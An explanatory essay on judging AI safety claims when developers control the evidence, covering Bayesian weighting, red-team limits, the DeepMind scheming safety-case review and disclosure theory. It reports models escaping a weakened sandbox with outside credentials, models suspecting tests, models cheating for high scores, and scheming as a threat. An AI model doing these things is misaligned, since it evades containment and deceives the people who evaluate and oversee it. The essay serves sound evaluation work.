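# Evaluating safety claims when the evaluated party controls the evidence

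## The problem and the example used throughout

A regulator has to decide whether a company may release a new AI system. The company says the system is safe and supplies test results to support this. Its own staff chose the tests, ran them and wrote them up, and the company will make a lot of money if the regulator approves the release. The regulator has to decide how much weight to give results produced this way.

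Drug regulators, financial auditors, courts and lenders have long had to rely on evidence controlled by the party they are evaluating, and economists, statisticians and legal scholars have developed theory about this problem. The *evaluated party* is the person, firm or AI system whose safety is in question and who gains from approval; in AI it is usually the developer. The *evaluator* decides whether to grant approval, and may be a regulator, a customer or a government safety institute. The theory covers how far the evaluator should discount the evidence, and whether a better test or a stricter standard still reduces mistakes once the evaluated party has adjusted to it.

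Developers of the most capable AI systems control much of the evidence about them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and argue from them that their models are safe enough to release. According to the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the models often do well at the dangerous tasks, and the companies usually don't explain why the results should reassure anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that outsiders who rely on public information also cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld its bad findings. In aviation, medicine and accounting, companies are not the only judges of their own work. Boeing, for example, does not decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes. Some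 recent work on AI governance does not address this problem. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) sets out a framework for acting on evidence about AI systems, but it does not cover evidence that someone can manipulate, and it lists this omission as a serious gap.

### Withholding, selection and manipulation

*Withholding* means not disclosing evidence one has. A house seller is withholding if they commissioned a survey, learned of damp in the cellar and never mentioned the survey. In the 1960s and 1970s, British American Tobacco did this on a larger scale by concealing evidence about the dangers of smoking, as Hiscott recounts in *Smokescreen* (2025).

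*Selection* means showing genuine results because they are favourable, or choosing a test because it is likely to produce favourable results. A job applicant does it when she lists only managers who liked her as referees. Every letter is sincere, but together they are misleading. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes a much larger example, in which a company worked with utilities across the United States to run 111 randomised trials of energy-saving measures. The early trials tended to take place at sites where the measures had a large effect, and the effect declined at later sites. Although the trials covered over 8 million people, it is still difficult to infer the average effect on the general population from them.

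*Manipulation* means changing what a test measures or records so that the result looks better than the truth. Examples include winding back a used car's odometer and Volkswagen's use of software that recognised when its diesel cars were undergoing an emissions test. A subtler form has occurred in clinical trials that use sealed envelopes to decide whether the next patient gets the drug or the placebo. Researchers have held envelopes up to the light and then steered patients with better prospects into the treatment group. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a finding that trials with poorly concealed allocation report treatment effects about 40% larger than properly randomised trials. In AI, Hiscott mentions reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model, rather than the one it released, to a benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models).

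Withholding, selecting and manipulating evidence can overlap. A developer that shows five good results out of eight has selected five and withheld three. Di Tillio and colleagues use "manipulation" for both selective reporting and tampering with the assignment of patients. The distinction is worth keeping because each practice leaves the evaluator in a different position. When a developer withholds a result, the evaluator has to guess what the developer knows. A selected result is true, and an evaluator who knew how the developer had picked it could interpret it correctly. Manipulation produces a false result that may look exactly like a true one.

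### What ordinary statistical inference assumes

When a statistician writes that a result would arise by chance only 5% of the time, the figure assumes that someone drew a sample, assigned the treatment and recorded the outcomes in a stated way, and would have reported whatever came out. Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the theory in the 1920s, wanted experimenters to assign treatments at random because the estimate of error is valid only if they do. The standard approach "does not model the researcher's motives", as Di Tillio and colleagues put it, so the calculation doesn't account for a researcher who wants a particular answer.

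Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, made part of this assumption explicit by working out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes some data to be missing. For Bayesian inference there are two conditions. The data must be "missing at random", which means roughly that, given the observed data, the chance of a value being missing does not depend on what the value was. The parameter that governs which data are missing must also be distinct from the parameter the analyst is trying to learn. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the harmless example of a weighing scale that runs out of batteries, where the lost readings have nothing to do with how heavy anyone was. A developer's unflattering safety results are missing because they were unflattering, so withholding and selection both break the first condition. Rubin's scheme does not cover manipulation, where the data may be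 complete but wrong.

A larger sample reduces random error but does not fix any of this. If a developer shows only its good runs, a sample of a thousand is as biased as a sample of ten.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and the two error rates

*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 70% becomes 7 to 3. The rule is then:

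odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a yes-or-no test, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) presents it as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

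The starting odds matter as much as the test. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) gives the example of a disease that 0.5% of people have and a test that detects it 99% of the time, with a 2% false positive rate. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50, which is strong evidence by most standards. But it raises the odds of disease only from about 1 to 200 to about 1 to 4, so the person probably does not have the disease.

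When the evaluator applies the rule to a developer's results, the evidence is that the developer has shown a pass. The likelihood ratio therefore has to compare how often developers with safe systems and developers with unsafe systems would show one. If everyone is honest and reports every result, this is the same as comparing how often safe and unsafe systems pass. Otherwise, the ratio can be much closer to 1.

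An evaluator's *false approval rate* is the share of unsafe systems that it approves, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of safe systems that it rejects. For a given test, a stricter standard usually lowers the false approval rate but raises the false rejection rate. The share of approved systems that are unsafe is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the systems submitted for approval are unsafe.

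### The honest baseline

Suppose that 70% of the systems developers submit are safe and 30% are unsafe. A single test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones when developers don't withhold, select or manipulate evidence. Approving an unsafe system carries a loss of 9, rejecting a safe one carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry no loss. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real AI test's performance.

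The losses from wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a system determine how sure the evaluator has to be that it is safe before approving it. If *p* is the probability that the system is safe, approving it has an expected loss of 9 × (1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p*. Approving has the lower expected loss when 9 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 90%. This probability, equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, is the *approval threshold*.

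Before any test, the odds of safety are 7 to 3, or 2.33, well below the 9 needed for approval, so an evaluator with no evidence should reject. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises the odds to 11.08 and the probability of safety to 91.7%, so the evaluator approves. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625, which lowers the probability to 12.7%, so the evaluator rejects.

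Out of 1,000 systems, 665 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones pass, while 35 safe ones and 240 unsafe ones fail. Approving only the systems that pass gives a loss of 60 × 9 = 540 from the unsafe systems approved and 35 × 1 = 35 from the safe systems rejected. The total is 575, or 0.575 per system. Rejecting every system gives a loss of 1 for each of the 700 safe ones, or 0.70 per system.

| Rule | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
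|---|---|---|---|
| Approve systems that pass | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 0% | 2.70 |

The honest test is worth 0.125 per case to the evaluator, the difference between 0.70 and 0.575. An evaluator who stops trusting the test can always fall back on 0.70 by ignoring it and rejecting.

The test has only a small advantage over blanket rejection. False approvals account for 0.54 of the 0.575, and each additional percentage point of unsafe systems that pass adds 0.027. If 24.6% of unsafe systems passed instead of 20%, that advantage would be gone, and a pass would no longer take the evaluator over the 90% threshold.

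### When the developer responds to the rule

So far the developer has only handed over a result. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can change when applicants consider their own interests, even if none of them cheats. In its example, a drug trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect only $5 million back, so it doesn't apply. If approval brings in $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million back, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, although the test's error rates are the same in both cases. A stricter test that passes only 0.5% of ineffective drugs would make applying with one unprofitable again, even at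 $1 billion.

The 70% in the honest baseline is therefore a simplification: it stays put however strict the evaluator is and however much approval is worth.

We can analyse these responses using the idea of an *equilibrium*, a situation in which each side's behaviour is its best response to the other's. The developer acts in its own best interest given how the evaluator decides, and the evaluator makes the best decisions it can given what developers actually do. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, for example, the evaluator cannot see the researcher manipulating but anticipates it correctly and adjusts. This may overestimate real evaluators, who can take years to recognise manipulation, and Di Tillio and colleagues also consider an evaluator who doesn't suspect it. Equilibrium is still a sensible standard for judging a reform, since a new test is of little use if it works only until developers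 learn how to get around it.

*Commitment* means binding oneself in advance to a decision rule, even if one would later prefer to depart from it. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a party to a conflict can often gain by limiting its own options, which the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* calls "burning its ships". Statistical models of approval tend to assume the evaluator can commit. In Bates and colleagues' model, the regulator moves first and publishes its terms. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) keeps that order of moves but lets the applicant stop its experiment at any time.

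Real evaluators may find it hard to keep to a standard they have announced. Suppose the regulator in the running example has said it will approve only systems that are at least 95% likely to be safe, and a developer honestly reports a pass that makes its system 91.7% likely to be safe. Rejecting the system now has an expected loss of 0.917, while approving it has an expected loss of 0.745. The regulator would therefore rather abandon its standard and approve the system, and developers who expect this will prepare for a standard of 90%.

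## Listing the evidence and who controls it

The running example has one test and one result, but a real safety report contains many results in support of several claims. The developer controls some of these results more closely than others, so the evaluator should list the evidence and work out who controlled each item before estimating any likelihood ratios.

### Making the list

The claim "This system is safe" is too broad for any one test to support. The evaluator first breaks it into subclaims narrow enough for a particular result to count for or against them. Developers already do part of this in their *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards. The evaluator should also list the claims that link test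 results to the conclusion, since these need evidence too. One such claim is that a system that fails a task in the laboratory could not do something similar outside it.

For each item of evidence, the evaluator then asks:

1. Who designed the test?
2. Who ran it?
3. Who chose what to report?
4. Who could have altered the result?
5. Could anyone outside repeat it?

If the developer hasn't answered one of these questions, the evaluator should write "not stated" and ask, rather than assume a favourable answer.

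The table below lists the evidence, and who controls it, for three claims in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The second claim has two items of evidence, one of them from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. For contrast, the last row covers a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

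| Claim and evidence | Designed | Ran | Chose what to report | Could have altered it | Outsiders could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons: biology and chemistry tests | Not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Well below human researchers at AI research: internal assessment | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not without company data |
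| Same claim: METR's tests | METR | METR | Anthropic, in its own summary | Anthropic, through the version it supplied | Only with similar access |
| No critical jailbreak found in Fable 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | Depends on who ran the search | Yes, the model is on general release |
| For contrast: GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a company network | AISI | AISI | AISI | OpenAI, through the version it supplied | Only with AISI's network |

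Even in the last row, the developer has some control, because only OpenAI could supply the version of the model that AISI tested, which lacked the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks. The evaluator should record which version each tester had.

The developer that writes a safety report also chooses what to compare its results with. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report switches between older Gemini models as the baseline, so that the new model always looks better.

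The AI system itself sometimes belongs in the "could have altered it" column. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But it also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

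A test that outsiders can't repeat may still be a good test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asks a model to predict the outcomes of biology experiments, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results are private, the model can't have learned them in training, but nobody else can check the score.

Developers sometimes report unflattering results even when they control the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in one set of security tests run without Anthropic's usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An evaluator can take an admission like this more or less at face value, since the developer had little reason to invent it.

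### What a clean result can prove

Anthropic found no critical jailbreak, but how much this shows depends on how hard people looked for one. For each item on the list, the evaluator should ask how much it could show if everyone involved had been honest. The answer is an upper limit on the item's weight, and sometimes that limit is so low that it hardly matters who controlled the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out this limit for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of test prompts. The chance that it answers one prompt harmlessly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it answers *n* independent prompts harmlessly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If unsafe systems have a harm rate of *p*ᵤ and safe ones a lower rate of *p*ₛ, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of:

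likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*ₛ) / (1 − *p*ᵤ)]ⁿ

Kaur's formula has the unsafe system on top, so the ratios in that paper are these turned upside down.

Suppose a test uses 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, and unsafe systems give a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often. A safe system then produces a clean result 77.1% of the time and an unsafe one 59.4% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.30. In the running example, a clean result would raise the probability of safety from 70% to 75%, below the 90% needed for approval. An evaluator who approved every system with a clean result and rejected the rest would approve 59.4% of unsafe systems and reject 22.9% of safe ones. The expected loss would be 1.76 per case, compared with 0.70 for rejecting everything.

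The result is weak because an unsafe system would give only about 0.5 harmful answers, on average, in 520 prompts, so seeing none is unsurprising. A stricter definition of "safe" doesn't help much. If safe systems never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be 1 / 0.594 = 1.68, and the probability of safety would still be just under 80%.

Approval in the running example requires a likelihood ratio of at least 9 / 2.33 = 3.86. The next table shows how many clean prompts the formula requires to reach that ratio, again assuming that safe systems have half the harm rate of unsafe ones.

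| Harm rate of unsafe systems | Chance that one gets through 520 prompts cleanly | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 268 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.30 | 2,698 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | about 27,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | about 270,000 |

The same 520 prompts are good evidence about a fairly common harm and almost no evidence about a rare one. Kaur stresses both points equally and objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A developer can also always state an upper bound on the harm rate. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That bound is useful, but it doesn't show whether the rate is as high as 1 in 10,000.

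The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but testers write many of them as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of variations and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation. It also requires information that developers rarely give. In a preliminary review of nine of their safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

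The test prompts also have to resemble the ones that matter. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they might still represent real attacks, as their designers intended.

A more discriminating test can provide much stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, which is enough for approval in the running example. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure has a ratio of only 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. Kaur invented these figures to show that a high success rate against unsafe systems isn't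 enough. Developers often build models known to have a dangerous capability, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often their tests detect it. An evaluator should ask for that figure, and for the rate at which the same procedure gets harmful output from acceptably safe systems.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and goes back to a 1983 medical statistics paper. It is harder to know which row of the table a real danger belongs in. Nobody has good estimates of how often a given model would provide serious help with a biological weapon, and Kaur assumes harm rates rather than measuring them.

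### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument claim by claim.

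Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case, working mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review near the end. The reviewers did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis, if there was one, or a description of who would use the model inside the company and under what oversight. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

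DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is operating in. DeepMind then argues that the model lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tasks designed to measure them.

The reviewers weighed the tests by comparing how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false, as in a likelihood ratio. They looked at whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model had really done badly on them, and how far the results applied to real use. They then graded the support for each claim on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

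They found moderate support for the claims that the stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, that the model did worse than humans on those tasks, and that it failed the situational awareness tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that a model which fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness. They also found only weak support for the two conclusions DeepMind needed, that the model lacks top human-level stealth and that it lacks sufficient situational awareness. For example, a model might fail because it is bad at planning or using tools, and might do better with the memory and extra tools it would have in real use.

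The reviewers chose not to report numerical likelihood ratios in their main findings because they considered the necessary estimates "highly subjective", the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured. The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it helped them think through the evidence, but they did not find its outputs useful. The same caution applies to the running example, which assumes the test's pass rates. An evaluator with real evidence could still try a range of plausible ratios and see whether the decision changes.

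One of the most important gaps was in the support for the claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind's argument relies on this claim, and DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" to support it. The reviewers found neither, only a short analogy with human employees. They also pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone acting stealthily. An evaluator who began with the list of tests rather than the list of claims could easily have missed this gap, because it didn't involve a test.

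The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's opposite bias, so their grades may be somewhat harsh. There is also little settled practice to compare those grades with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists a range of research on safety cases for AI alignment and notes that none of it has been formally peer reviewed. Some of the same reviewers have since warned against taking comfort from a safety case merely because it exists. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce a coherent case that nobody properly understands.

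### Several results from one source

DeepMind's safety case included eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that there were only about three distinct tests.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several results is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the system is safe. Suppose the developer in the running example reports passes on two tests, each of which passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Multiplying the ratios gives 4.75 × 4.75 = 22.6, which raises the probability of safety to 98.1%.

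Now suppose the developer ran both tests with the same software, and a flaw in it hides dangerous behaviour in some systems. Three quarters of the unsafe systems that pass the first test do so because of this flaw, so they are certain to pass the second. The other quarter still have a 20% chance of passing the second. An unsafe system that passes the first test therefore has a 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 80% chance of passing the second, and 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of unsafe systems pass both. If safe systems still pass each test independently, 90.25% of them pass both. The likelihood ratio is 0.9025 / 0.16 = 5.64, and the probability that the system is safe is 92.9%.

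| Rule | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve after one pass | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |
| Approve after two independent passes | 4% | 9.75% | 0.176 |
| Approve after two passes that share the flaw | 16% | 9.75% | 0.500 |

The second test helps, but much less than it seems to. Here the evaluator would approve the system whether or not it multiplied the ratios, because both probabilities are above the 90% threshold. If the loss from approving an unsafe system were 40 instead of 9, the threshold would be 97.6%, and an evaluator that multiplied the ratios would approve a system it should reject.

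The flaw lets 15% of unsafe systems through however many tests the developer runs on the same software. The combined likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1 / 0.15 = 6.7, and the probability of safety can't exceed 94%.

Results can also go wrong together for reasons other than faulty software. The same team may have made the same mistake in several tests, or a developer willing to alter one result may have altered the rest. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all the tests it recognises are affected. The evaluator can use the list to look for these connections, and should group items that have the same names in the same columns. Each group should get little more weight than its strongest item unless there is good reason to think the results could have failed separately. Multiplying ratios between groups is safer, though outside tests can also share a weakness with the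 developer's own, for instance if everyone tested the same unrepresentative version of the model.

Evidence from a separate source is also more likely to contradict the developer. The startup Gray Swan says it pays for its own public tests of AI models and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In its latest tests, the rate at which models cheated to get a high score ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for this kind of risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, argues that the company could not be confident of this after METR's estimate, although the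 estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability.

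## Bare claims and missing reports

An evaluator who lists the evidence behind a safety report will find little or none for some claims, such as DeepMind's claim about humans under ordinary oversight. The evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give the bare claim, and what to conclude from the lack of a report that could have supported it.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Suppose a developer in the running example submits no test results, only the sentence "Our system is safe." Developers want approval equally whether their systems are safe or unsafe, and any of them can easily write this sentence. Since they all make the claim, its likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of safety stays at 70%, and the evaluator rejects the system.

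Economists call such claims *cheap talk*. More detail or a more confident tone doesn't make them more credible if an unsafe developer can copy it. Cheap talk can be informative when the developer and the evaluator want roughly the same thing. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its system caused, it might not want to release an unsafe one, and the evaluator could take its word more seriously.

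A claim also becomes informative when lying is costly, for example because customers stop trusting a company that lied or courts make it pay damages. The cost has to fall specifically on false claims. If every developer pays the same filing fee and files anyway, the likelihood ratio is still 1. An unsafe developer will lie if approval is worth more than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure. If approval is worth $500 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the loss has to be more than $5 billion to deter lying.

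Some developers have more to lose than others, so a given penalty will deter only some of them. If it stops a share *d* of unsafe developers from claiming to be safe, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − *d*). Deterring 40% of them raises the probability of safety to only 80%. Approval requires a ratio of 3.86, so the penalty has to deter at least 74%. If it deters 80%, the ratio is 5, slightly above the honest test's 4.75, and the expected loss from approving everyone who makes the claim is 0.54 per case. Strong liability could therefore work as well as a decent test, but only if somebody eventually finds out which systems were unsafe and can trace the harm to the developer.

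In the extreme case, fear of punishment stops everyone from lying. Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, treat testimony under an effective perjury law as equivalent to a document that nobody can forge. The developer can then choose only whether to speak, and the evaluator can learn something from its silence.

### Unravelling

Suppose every developer has a verified safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. A developer can show its score or keep quiet, but it can't change it. Each developer wants the evaluator to think its score is high. The evaluator assumes that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers.

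1. If everyone kept quiet, the evaluator would assume a score of 3. A developer with a 5 does better by showing it.
2. The silent developers now have scores from 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5. A developer with a 4 does better by showing it.
3. The average falls to 2, so a developer with a 3 shows its score.
4. The average falls to 1.5, so a developer with a 2 shows its score.
5. Only developers with a 1 are left, and they gain nothing either way. The evaluator treats silence as a 1.

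Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Rappoport (2025) explains in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* that in the early models, the informed party may be vague but may not lie. A developer with a score of 3 could truthfully say it scored "at least 2", but the evaluator would then assume a 2, since a developer with a higher score would have said so.

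The argument depends on several assumptions. If they all held in practice, regulators would hardly need disclosure rules. One is that the developer can't fake its score. Another is that disclosure has no drawbacks for the developer. Suppose it had a drawback as large as the benefit of looking 0.6 points better. A developer with a 2 would then keep quiet, because disclosure would raise its apparent score by only half a point. Publishing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may have such a drawback, since the details could themselves be dangerous.

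An evaluator also needs to know what the developer wants it to believe. A developer might want a regulator to think its model is bad at hacking and a customer to think the model is good at hacking, so silence about a hacking test is hard to interpret. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) adds that a firm may hide a good result today to avoid having to disclose a worse one later.

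Finally, the evaluator must know that the developer has a score and must draw the right conclusion when the developer doesn't show it, but both assumptions often fail.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed the case in which the informed party may have no evidence. A party that has evidence can pretend to have none instead of showing it. If a party shows nothing, the evaluator can't tell whether it is hiding something, because a party without evidence can't prove that it has none.

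Suppose some developers in the running example have a conclusive result, which shows for certain whether their system is safe, and safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to have one. Developers show good results and hide bad ones. If 80% of developers have a conclusive result, then out of 1,000 developers, 560 of the 700 safe ones show a result and 140 have nothing to show. All 300 unsafe developers are silent, because they either have no result or are hiding it. The probability that a silent developer's system is safe is therefore 140 / 440, or 32%. If only 50% of developers have a conclusive result, 350 safe developers are silent along with the same 300 unsafe ones, and the probability is 54%.

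In general, the likelihood ratio of silence is the share of developers without conclusive results. The table assumes that the evaluator approves systems with a good result and rejects those whose developers are silent.

| Developers with conclusive results | Probability of safety after silence | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |
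| 50% | 54% | 0% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 32% | 0% | 20% | 0.14 |
| 95% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0.035 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows full unravelling. In the rows above it, safe developers with no results suffer because the evaluator can't distinguish them from developers hiding bad results.

Hiding bad results doesn't change any of the evaluator's decisions in this table. If every developer with a result disclosed it, those still silent would be 70% likely to have a safe system, and the evaluator would reject them anyway. Hiding matters when the evaluator would otherwise have approved a silent developer.

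The same uncertainty can stop unravelling partway. In the example with five scores, suppose that 80% of developers have a score and the rest would average 3 if tested. The evaluator then treats a silent developer as if it had scored about 2.08, so a developer that scored 2 does slightly better by hiding its score. If 90% of developers have scores, the evaluator treats a silent developer as if it had scored about 1.71, so the developer that scored 2 discloses.

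### Expecting more evidence to exist

Jung and Kwon showed that the more likely a party is to have evidence, the worse its silence looks. Rappoport generalises this to parties that may hold many pieces of evidence and can choose which to show.

The generalisation needs a definition of "more evidence". Suppose one type of developer has results A and B and another has only A. The first can *mimic* the second by hiding B. An evaluator expects more evidence if, for every such pair, it considers the type that could do the mimicking relatively more likely. In symbols, *f* expects more evidence than *g* if

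*f*(*t*) / *f*(*t*′) ≥ *g*(*t*) / *g*(*t*′)

whenever type *t* can mimic type *t*′. In the running example, the ratio of unsafe developers with a hidden result to developers with no result is 240 to 200 when results exist in 80% of cases, and 150 to 500 when they exist in 50%. The evaluator in the first case therefore expects more evidence.

Rappoport proves that an evaluator who expects more evidence responds to every type of developer at least as harshly as one who expects less, whatever the evaluator's preferences. Conversely, if two evaluators consider the same types possible and one is at least as harsh towards every type under all preferences, that evaluator must expect more evidence in this sense. The theorem applies to the equilibrium that is best for the evaluator.

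The obvious explanation, that parties who hide evidence have worse evidence than the parties they mimic, doesn't always hold. Rappoport imagines a prosecutor with a witness who saw the defendant commit a crime at about 8 am. This helps the case, but adding a second witness who saw the defendant commit it at about 11 would get the case thrown out. A prosecutor who presents only the first witness might be hiding the second, and may do no better than one with no witness. A juror who expects the prosecutor to have more evidence thinks it more likely that the prosecutor has one useful witness rather than none, which by itself helps the prosecution. The theorem shows that the overall effect still can't favour the prosecutor.

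There is some evidence that real jurors think this way. Rappoport cites a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. Lawyers call this the "CSI effect".

The theorem helps explain what happens when a regulator requires developers to run and register tests. If the requirement raises the share of developers with conclusive results from 50% to 80%, the probability that a silent developer is safe falls from 54% to 32%. But the share of safe developers that win approval rises from 50% to 80%, because more of them have a result to show. Rappoport distinguishes these effects, since a developer never gains when the evaluator merely thinks it has more evidence, but developers may gain on average from actually having more.

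A poorly enforced rule could therefore make things worse for honest developers. If the evaluator assumes that 80% of developers have results when only 50% do, it will judge silent developers more harshly than it should.

A test register lets the evaluator see which silent developers have a result, so in the running example a registered test with no published result means that the system is unsafe. However, if testing is optional, a developer that expects a bad result can stay off the register by not testing. Requiring every developer to run the test, as well as register it, prevents this.

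A reputation for publishing bad news has the opposite effect. Suppose that 80% of developers have results, and that half of the unsafe developers with results disclose them anyway. If a developer stays silent, the probability that it is safe is then 44% instead of 32%. Rappoport proves in general that a strategic party does at least as well when the evaluator thinks it more likely to be honest. Admissions like Anthropic's about Claude Opus 5.5 can therefore help a company later, when it has no results to show.

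### Lost and destroyed records

Courts drew conclusions from missing evidence long before economists modelled it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to presume that it was of the finest quality and to set the damages accordingly. This is an *adverse inference*, a conclusion that missing or destroyed evidence would have hurt the party that held it. As in unravelling, the jury assumed the worst for the party that withheld the evidence.

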